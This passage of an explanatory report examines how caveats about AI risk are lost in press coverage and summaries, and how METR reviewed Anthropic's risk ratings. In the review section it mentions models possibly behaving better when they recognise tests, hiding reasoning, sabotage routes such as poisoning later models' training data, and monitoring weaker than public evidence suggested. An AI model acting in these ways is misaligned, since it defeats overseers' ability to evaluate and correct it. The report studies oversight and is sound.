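| The Indian Express | No | 1.5 to 2.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infobae | Yes | Both ranges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marketplace | "Certain tasks" | No | Yes | Bottlenecks not mentioned | No |
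| Rodriguez | Yes | 1.3 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a speed-up became "recursive self-improvement"

Much of the commentary was about recursive self-improvement, or RSI, the idea that AI could build better AI, which would then build even better AI. People use the term differently. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing and developing its successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the AP quotes, means AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Some RSI is already happening by Amodei's definition, but not by the newspaper's, because METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

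The blogger twyman wrote that METR's "audit" suggests frontier models "may have crossed a line into recursive self-improvement". The post gives no estimate, range or task limit, and it turns a finding about one company into a finding about frontier models in general. The only caveat left is the word "may". Anthropic has a threshold for doubling the pace of its progress, and a METR researcher had said publicly that the company appeared to have crossed it. Twyman may have confused that threshold with recursive self-improvement. Twyman, who admits to not being an AI expert, also judged the danger partly by the AI researcher Paul Christiano's tone of voice in an interview.

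Two alarmed writers, thezvi and Rodriguez, kept more of the caveats than the AP did. Although thezvi thinks RSI may be less than a year away and would probably kill everyone, he quotes METR's conclusions at length, including the task limit, both ranges and the doubts about bottlenecks, and he lists ways the forecast could fail. Rodriguez calls the assessment possibly the scariest AI report she has ever seen, but she spends a whole section on whether METR could be wrong.

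These accounts of METR's report are less careful in their short phrases than in their long explanations. A heading in the podcast transcript reads "AI is now building AI twice as fast". METR estimated how fast the models are improving, not how fast AI builds them, and people still do most of the directing. On uncutnews.ch, the full list of METR's caveats comes after a preface in which the editor, Patrick Wood, counts 153 uses of the word "acceleration" in the report. He then cuts his own estimate of the doubling time for AI's abilities to 3.0 months. METR gave no such figure, but readers who stop at the preface will see it and miss the caveats.

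### An earlier case: METR's time horizons

METR's most famous result had a rougher journey. In March 2025 it published a way to compare AI models by the length of the tasks they can do. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to the models, and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, the researchers then choose a success rate and read off the task length at which the curve reaches it. The curve can be written as

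P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a skilled person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is exactly one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The study's shortest tasks were 66 software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and its longest were research problems that take an expert eight hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in May 2025 that people were widely treating the result as proof that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. The blog's author thought the study provided little evidence about that timeline, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

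The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that METR's paper was careful but that its blog post and tweets dropped the paper's qualifications. He was right about the tweets. METR's announcement on X described a kind of "Moore's Law for AI agents" in which the length of tasks AIs can do doubles every seven months. It left out that the tasks were mostly software and that "can do" meant succeeding half the time.

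METR's blog post explained the success rate and kept the word "software" in its forecast. But the summary at the top of the post omits the forecast's condition in the paper's abstract, that the results generalise to real-world software tasks. The paper's title was also too broad, since it referred to "long tasks" without limiting them to software. METR's home page now lists the study as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

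Other people then widened the claim further. In July 2025, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported in a headline that AI models' *ability* doubles every seven months (張, 2025, *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*). A model that goes from one-hour to two-hour tasks hasn't necessarily become twice as able in any other sense. The article does give the 50% success rate, but well below the headline.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The newsletter Natural 20 told its readers that the same model could "reliably complete" tasks that take experts over five hours, though a model that fails about half the time on tasks of roughly that length would not normally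 be called reliable.

Natural 20 also used a measure of uncertainty to make a model sound more impressive. It gave an estimate of 14.5 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and added that the confidence interval "stretches up to 98 hours", but left out the lower end. Understanding AI reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for that model. The interval was so wide because Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its limit was. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

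Careful outlets make mistakes with caveats too. The Decoder warns that METR's test "only covers 14 samples", but the test includes 66 very short tasks alone. The figure probably refers to tasks in one range of lengths. A reader who took 14 as the total would trust the result less than they should.

In January 2026 METR researcher Thomas Kwa answered several misreadings, and METR (2026) stated that a 50% time horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. The human times are also uncertain. The horizons would be shorter if METR had timed the best engineers, who would be faster than the people it timed, but averaging the human times in the more familiar way would have raised the averages by about 25%.

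METR's own short posts also improved. When METR (2025) announced a result for Claude Opus 4.1 that September, it gave the estimate (1 hour 45 minutes), the success rate (50%), the 95% confidence interval (50 to 195 minutes) and the type of task (software engineering), all of which fits in one sentence on social media.

### The authors' summaries or the press?

In the health studies, most of the caveats that were lost disappeared on the authors' side. The time-horizon study fits that pattern because METR left the software limit out of its announcement. Anthropic's weapons conclusions fit too, since the company left their main caveat, which was in the system card, out of its executive summary. The November assessment doesn't fit, because METR included every important caveat in its summary and they were lost in the news reports and commentary.

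These AI cases can't show how common each kind of loss is, because they are a handful of prominent examples rather than a roughly random sample like the one Sumner and colleagues drew by university and date. Together with the health trial, though, they suggest that the two steps matter in different ways. Journalists hardly ever restored a caveat that the press release lacked, and even a caveat in the release had only a modest chance of reaching readers.

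A caveat's chance of surviving seems to depend partly on where it is. The Indian Express printed METR's confidence interval because it was in the sentence the newspaper quoted. METR didn't mention in its sentence about the index that the scores come from well-specified tasks. If it had, the newspaper would probably have printed that too.

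## How do readers take risk words and admissions of uncertainty?

Readers can see a caveat and still misunderstand it. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for fellow intelligence analysts, Sherman Kent described how he discovered this. In March 1951, the Board of National Estimates, on which he sat, told the US government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked him what odds the board meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

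Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. One said 20 to 80, another said 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. Because they all liked the phrase, nobody had noticed that they disagreed about whether an attack was more likely than not.

Kent made a table assigning numbers to five expressions. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this made language falsely precise. He conceded one of their points, that many readers are "poets" too and will miss a carefully defined meaning. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other terms.

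### How far readers stray from the official meaning

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has given seven expressions fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers take them that way. In the study, 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each was meant to convey.

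Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the official table, and some saw a numerical range beside each expression. When the sentence contained no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the official range. Printing the range beside the words reduced this to 41%. Without numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With numbers, it fell to 17%, which is still too high.

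Double negatives probably aren't the main explanation for the high numbers. Three of the six sentences that used "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained another negative, as in "very unlikely that … will not continue", and readers who lost track of the negatives would have given a high number. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same expression.

The pattern holds well beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the climate scientists intended. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers' answers in this survey matched the official meaning 40% of the time when the text gave the range in brackets, and 27% when they had only a link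 to the table. Readers followed the link about one time in eight.

Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 924 people, about half of them in Australia, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Each person gave a lowest and a highest probability for an expression, and the researchers calculated how much this range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone answered 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

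The average overlap was 32% for words alone, 39% with a link to the table and 66% with the range in brackets. Only about half of the people given the link opened the table. Answers also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely". This is awkward for AI companies, whose safety conclusions are mostly about things they consider unlikely.

A reader who sees "very unlikely (5–20%)" and answers "5 to 20" may only be copying the range. The experiments show that readers notice a number in the sentence but mostly miss one in an appendix. They don't show whether readers remember the number the next day or make better decisions with it.

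Experts' odd definitions could be part of the problem. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) derived new ranges from the way Americans use the expressions and checked them against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Even definitions based on ordinary usage failed to match most answers, because people don't agree on what the expressions mean.

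### Two official scales

US intelligence analysts now have their own scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The scale uses some of the same expressions as the IPCC's but defines them differently.

| IPCC expression | Probability | ICD 203 expression | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
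| Very likely | Over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

A climate scientist would call a 15% chance "unlikely", while an intelligence analyst would call it "very unlikely". The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 0.5% chance fits three of its terms. The ranges in ICD 203, which analysts use, meet only at the edges. That makes them easier to follow, but they stop at 1%, so an analyst has no approved word for anything rarer.

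ICD 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people often confuse in ordinary speech. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the analyst's grounds are for that judgement. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because doing so could confuse readers. A one-word rating can't distinguish the two. For example, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" mainly because it had become less confident.

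Readers who ask a chatbot what "unlikely" means may not get the writer's definition. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how language models put numbers on such words. Most models were reasonably consistent when they translated a word into a number and back, but a few did no better than chance.

### Why "low" is harder for a catastrophe

"Low" isn't on either scale. It usually describes a risk, which depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a certain accident would kill a million people. If its chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected number of deaths is 10,000 a year, and if its chance is 1 in a million a year, the expected number is one. A company could honestly call either risk "low", and a reader who sees only that word can't tell which risk the company means.

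Calling a risk "low" also leaves out the time period, which affects how large the risk is. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 10% over a decade and about 40% over 50 years, if the chance stays the same. Under ICD 203, analysts should address an outcome's likelihood, timing and nature, but "low" gives only the likelihood. The outcome may also be unclear, since "catastrophe" could mean a thousand deaths or a billion.

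Even when a company gives numbers, a word like "low" can cover a very wide range. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's "low" means anything from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, according to thezvi. The top of that range would count as "almost no chance" under ICD 203, yet most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1 in 50 chance of crashing.

It isn't clear whether readers overestimate or underestimate very small risks. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, reports that, on average, people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk. In European medicine leaflets, "rare" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, so these readers would overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

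Severity may have the opposite effect. In *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, Patt and Schrag (2003) tested undergraduate science students and concluded that fixed definitions of probability words could lead readers to underestimate the chance of very damaging outcomes. People tend to choose stronger words for more serious events, so readers may expect some exaggeration and discount for it. If the writer has followed a fixed scale instead, those readers' estimates will be too low. The IPCC experiments can't settle the question for AI because they mostly tested expressions such as "likely" and "unlikely", not chances of 1 in 10,000.

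Readers can also mistake a statement about whether something *can* cause harm for a statement about how much harm to expect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives the example of processed meat, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer put in its top category of carcinogens in 2015. The announcement caused widespread alarm, but the category reflects how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. Readers could easily make the same mistake with a report that a model "has" a dangerous ability.

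### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Press officers and scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, one group read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other participants read similar texts about tigers in India or global temperatures.

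The researchers asked people separately how much they trusted the number and how much they trusted the report's writers. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance. Average trust in the writers was nearly the same with no uncertainty (4.55) and with the range (4.58), but fell to 4.19 with the vague statement.

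In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues reported similar experiments from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Some also saw the wide range (10% to 34%), and some saw the vague statement. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, used current and predicted deaths.

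The changes in the table are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. "No clear change" means the difference could be due to chance.

| Experiment | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague statement: trust in number | Vague statement: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four online experiments | −0.15 | No clear change | −0.55 | −0.21 |
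| van der Bles and colleagues, BBC News website | No clear change | No clear change | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | No clear change | −0.19 | −0.09 |
| Kerr and colleagues, UK | No clear change | No clear change | −0.25 | No clear change |

The BBC experiment is the most realistic of these. Visitors to the BBC's site saw one of three versions of a real news story about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain, but trust in the figure, the statisticians and the journalist stayed about the same. People who answer a survey in the middle of a news story may be unusually patient, and these respondents already rated the statisticians highly.

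Some loss of trust in a number is reasonable, since an uncertain figure deserves less weight than an exact one. A company would have a better reason to hesitate to give ranges if they made readers trust the source less, but they didn't in any of these experiments.

The results don't show that numbers are better than words in general. The range showed readers how far off the figure might be and the statement didn't, so the two differed partly in how much information they gave. When van der Bles and colleagues added only a softer word, "estimated" or "around", trust didn't fall, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either.

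Readers seem to notice that a figure has a range more than they notice how wide the range is. In one experiment, people shown a range half the original width found the figure about as uncertain as people shown one twice the original width. A company that publishes a very wide range can't assume that readers will see how little it knows.

### Cancer news and vaccines

Experiments on more specific admissions have found more mixed effects. In 2008 the communication researcher Jakob Jensen published an experiment in which 601 people read news stories about cancer research, some of which mentioned the study's limitations. Readers found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when the story attributed the limitations to the scientists who had done the research. The same limitations helped less when attributed to outside scientists. A limitation such as a small sample is concrete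 and shows that the researchers have thought about their own work, which may be why it helped when "could be somewhat higher or lower" did not.

Kerr and colleagues never found that admitting uncertainty raised trust, and they list earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, telling people "We are not exactly sure how effective" a flu vaccine would be reduced trust in the people who said it. In another, warning that an estimate of the UK's economic output would probably be revised made no difference to trust. In a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths, people who saw a range expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number. In Kerr and colleagues' own experiments, a range made no clear difference to trust in the source.

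Trust and behaviour can also move in opposite directions. In 2021 Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues reported experiments on COVID-19 vaccines with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust. Whether openness succeeds therefore depends on whether the authorities want people to take this vaccine or to trust what they say about later ones.

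Most of these experiments measured trust minutes after people had read the text, before they could find out whether the claim was right. In a smaller UK trial published in 2022, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues had people read either a certain or an openly uncertain announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, then told them that the vaccine's effectiveness was in doubt. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version. AI companies also revise their claims, so any loss of trust from sounding certain may appear only after a correction.

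Readers can react in opposite ways to the same statement of uncertainty, and an average can hide this. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, describes studies in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women in the less educated groups and reduced their trust in the information, while women in the more educated groups generally wanted patients to see it. A company that tests its summaries only on its own staff would hear mostly from people like those in the more educated groups.

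### Experiments on AI warnings

Few experiments have tested how the public reads statements about AI risk, and apparently none has tested how people read a developer's own description of a risk as "low" or "very low". The closest recent one is about chatbots that answer health questions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 500 US adults. One group of 116 saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards that each described a risk and gave an example conversation. Some cards were specifically about health, and some participants also saw an explanation of why chatbots make such errors.

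The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health reduced trust more than general cards did, and explaining the causes had no clear additional effect. But the cards didn't make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

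So people became warier but didn't feel better able to judge. The experiment can't show whether the wariness was justified, because the researchers didn't check whether participants later made better choices. It also can't show how much of the effect came from what the cards said and how much from making people pay attention to them. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card and rate its importance, which people don't do with a notice at the bottom of a screen.

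The cards' effect also depended on what people used a chatbot for. The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but had no clear effect on their preference for chatbots as company when lonely. A general warning about risk probably won't influence users who don't see what they are doing as risky.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared trust with performance by asking 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One of five introductions warned that a small change to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the program's answer. Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's trust in each prediction matched the program's accuracy. But the set of predictions people saw explained much more of the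 variation than the introduction did. Readers of a summary see no predictions, or only the ones they get from using the product.

Readers also bring their own ideas about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, at a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion. There was no comparison group, and people who attend such an event aren't typical. But a reader who already puts the risk at 50% will probably think that a company that calls it "low" is ignorant or doing public relations.

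### What might not carry over to AI companies

Most of the evidence comes from weather, medicine, intelligence and official statistics. The finding that people put different numbers on the same word probably applies to AI safety too, since it has appeared in many languages and subjects. The findings about trust are less certain to apply.

Van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues studied direct uncertainty, their term for how far off a number might be. The most important caveats about AI safety are often indirect, which means they are about the quality of the evidence. For example, Anthropic says that a good score on a DNA test may not mean the design would work in a living cell, and it can't express that caveat as a range around the score. Jensen's cancer stories are closer to the AI safety case, because their caveats were about how the research was done.

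The ranges in the experiments were also modest. The widest in the unemployment texts was a fall of between 17,000 and 215,000, where the top is about 13 times the bottom. In Anthropic's estimate of the risk from new weapons, the top is 400 times the bottom. Nobody knows whether readers would take such a range as honest or as a sign that the company has no idea, and either reading would be fair.

The biggest difference is that an AI company sells the product it is describing, so it gains if people believe the model is safe. A government statistician gains nothing if people believe that unemployment is exactly 3.9%. Readers may find a company's admission of weakness especially credible because it could cost the company money. They may equally see it as a disclaimer its lawyers asked for, or as a boast about the model's power. We can't tell from the experiments on statistics and vaccines which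 reaction to expect, since none of their sources was selling an AI model.

Companies also start from a weaker position than the UK's official statisticians, whom the BBC's readers rated highly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. When trust is already this weak, giving a range may do less damage to it, but calling a risk "low", however carefully, may also do little to reassure anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to research from several industries in which people found an organisation's claims more credible after an outside audit than when the organisation reported on itself. Many readers may care more about who checked the word "low" than about the number printed beside it.

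## What have outside reviewers found when they compared public claims with the evidence?

METR, the non-profit that produced the time-horizon studies, reviewed Anthropic's risk ratings five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time it considered both whether Anthropic's conclusion was right and whether Anthropic had made a good case for it, since a correct conclusion can rest on a faulty argument.

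| Review | Danger | What METR had to go on | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal documents, staff interviews | Agreed the risk was very low | Good enough, with three significant problems |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other internal material | Agreed it was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
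| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automates research | February report and some internal material | Agreed it was very low | Did not adequately support the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in the models of July 2026 | Internal version of the August report, nothing else | Best guess was that it was low | Far from adequate for ruling misalignment out |
| November 2026 | July's models automate research | Private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Agreed it was low | Public report understated how much progress had sped up |

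METR agreed with the rating every time, so a journalist could truthfully write that independent reviewers accept Anthropic's view of the risk. That sentence would omit that METR found Anthropic's supporting argument adequate in 2025 but mostly did not in 2026. The reviews cover different dangers, so the two years aren't directly comparable, but it is probably harder to argue that a more capable model is harmless.

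### Why METR agreed

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk of sabotage by the company's models at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the uncensored text, a critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests, and answers from key employees. The reviewers agreed that each of nine routes to sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models, added little risk. They only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks, because a model might act on a simple bad intention without writing it down.

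The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of them. But METR was itself inconsistent about the risk rating. It agreed in its executive summary that the risk was "low" and later in the same document that it was "very low", which Anthropic treats as a different rating.

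In March 2026, METR worried that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is reasonable to use, but it isn't available when deciding whether to release a model.

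Two months later, METR was much more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all answered "no", up to one in six of the company's staff could still have thought "yes".

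METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on information that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, but METR still found the support inadequate in its updated review. METR recommends reading the original review, which better shows how Anthropic argues before an outsider has corrected it.

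METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could take over the work completely. By November, this danger was the main subject of METR's assessment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training contributed less to their view. They describe their work as relatively lightweight. Their main reason gets weaker with every new model, and Anthropic had released at least three newer ones by the time the review came out. A low rating based on good safeguards could last longer, but a summary that gave only the rating would hide this difference.

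Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### A number just under the threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But the reviewers thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

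In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times by one of the company's main indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

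The public wording was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the figure is 1.97 or 1.3, and the difference matters a great deal when the threshold is 2. Chan and Huamani report that METR's overall judgement was that the public version "understates the level of acceleration". When news stories dropped the caveats about METR's November assessment, anyone could check them against the original, but only someone with access to both versions of Anthropic's report could have noticed the caveat missing from the public one.

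### What a redaction statement tells readers

Reviewers who see confidential material usually have to let the company remove some of it before they publish. A redaction statement tells readers whether the company removed anything and whether the conclusions depended on it. For the November reviews, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, but METR kept the right to disclose any removal and say whether any of its findings relied significantly on the missing material.

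The statement can be a single sentence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted in the text, none of the companies withheld anything else important to METR's conclusions. The statement on the October misalignment review is longer because the terms were worse, allowing Anthropic to remove any passage or stop publication. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion.

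Companies also redact their own reports, and outsiders can check those decisions too. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full sabotage report and the version it intended to publish, and METR considered four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its public reasons for removing it were good ones
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
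- whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts small and justified. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be sure the rest of the text was complete. METR asked for one improvement. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR thought this evidence was important. Anthropic kept the figures secret but described what it had shown METR, so readers at least knew what kind of evidence existed.

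### What Anthropic removed in November

The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were far larger. METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removed material was hard to describe without revealing it.

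thezvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outside experts can't help with a question on which METR admitted that it was unsure. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, Chan and Huamani report. Outsiders therefore can't settle the dispute over Toby Ord's lower estimate of the speed-up.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the decision in a statement that Chan and Huamani quote. He argued that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a tradeoff.

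The argument about a roadmap is plausible, since a description of what speeds up AI research is useful to any company that wants to go faster. But commercial and safety reasons justify removing the same passages, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, would have removed for safety alone.

Because evidence was removed, METR says, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". According to Brinsa, "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, but not all, thought that progress had roughly doubled. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Other experts might well have reached a different figure from the same data. The redaction statement is valuable because it makes readers aware of all this,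 but it can't replace the evidence.

### Are the reviewers independent enough?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place supervisors inside banks and the banks can't remove them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no power over the company that Anthropic couldn't take away.

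METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges credits METR for disclosing this but thinks METR understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and SE Gyges suspects that METR would not meet the same standard.

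Money is less of a concern. Chan and Huamani report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, though AI companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But METR depends on Anthropic for access to the company's internal data, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

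Companies also choose their reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story on CNA from October 2026. The companies feared that findings would leak trade secrets. But the same information can be both a trade secret and important evidence about a model's risks.

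METR called the August report far from adequate at a time when Anthropic could have blocked the review, which suggests that METR doesn't only write what Anthropic wants to hear. Still, it has never rejected one of Anthropic's ratings. Outsiders can't tell from the reviews alone whether the ratings were right or METR was too lenient. Anthropic also might not have invited a harsher reviewer.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and the design of the models. CNA reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings but can still require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was redacted. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had called on developers to allow private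 interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Other reviewers have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where reviewers do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after this review.

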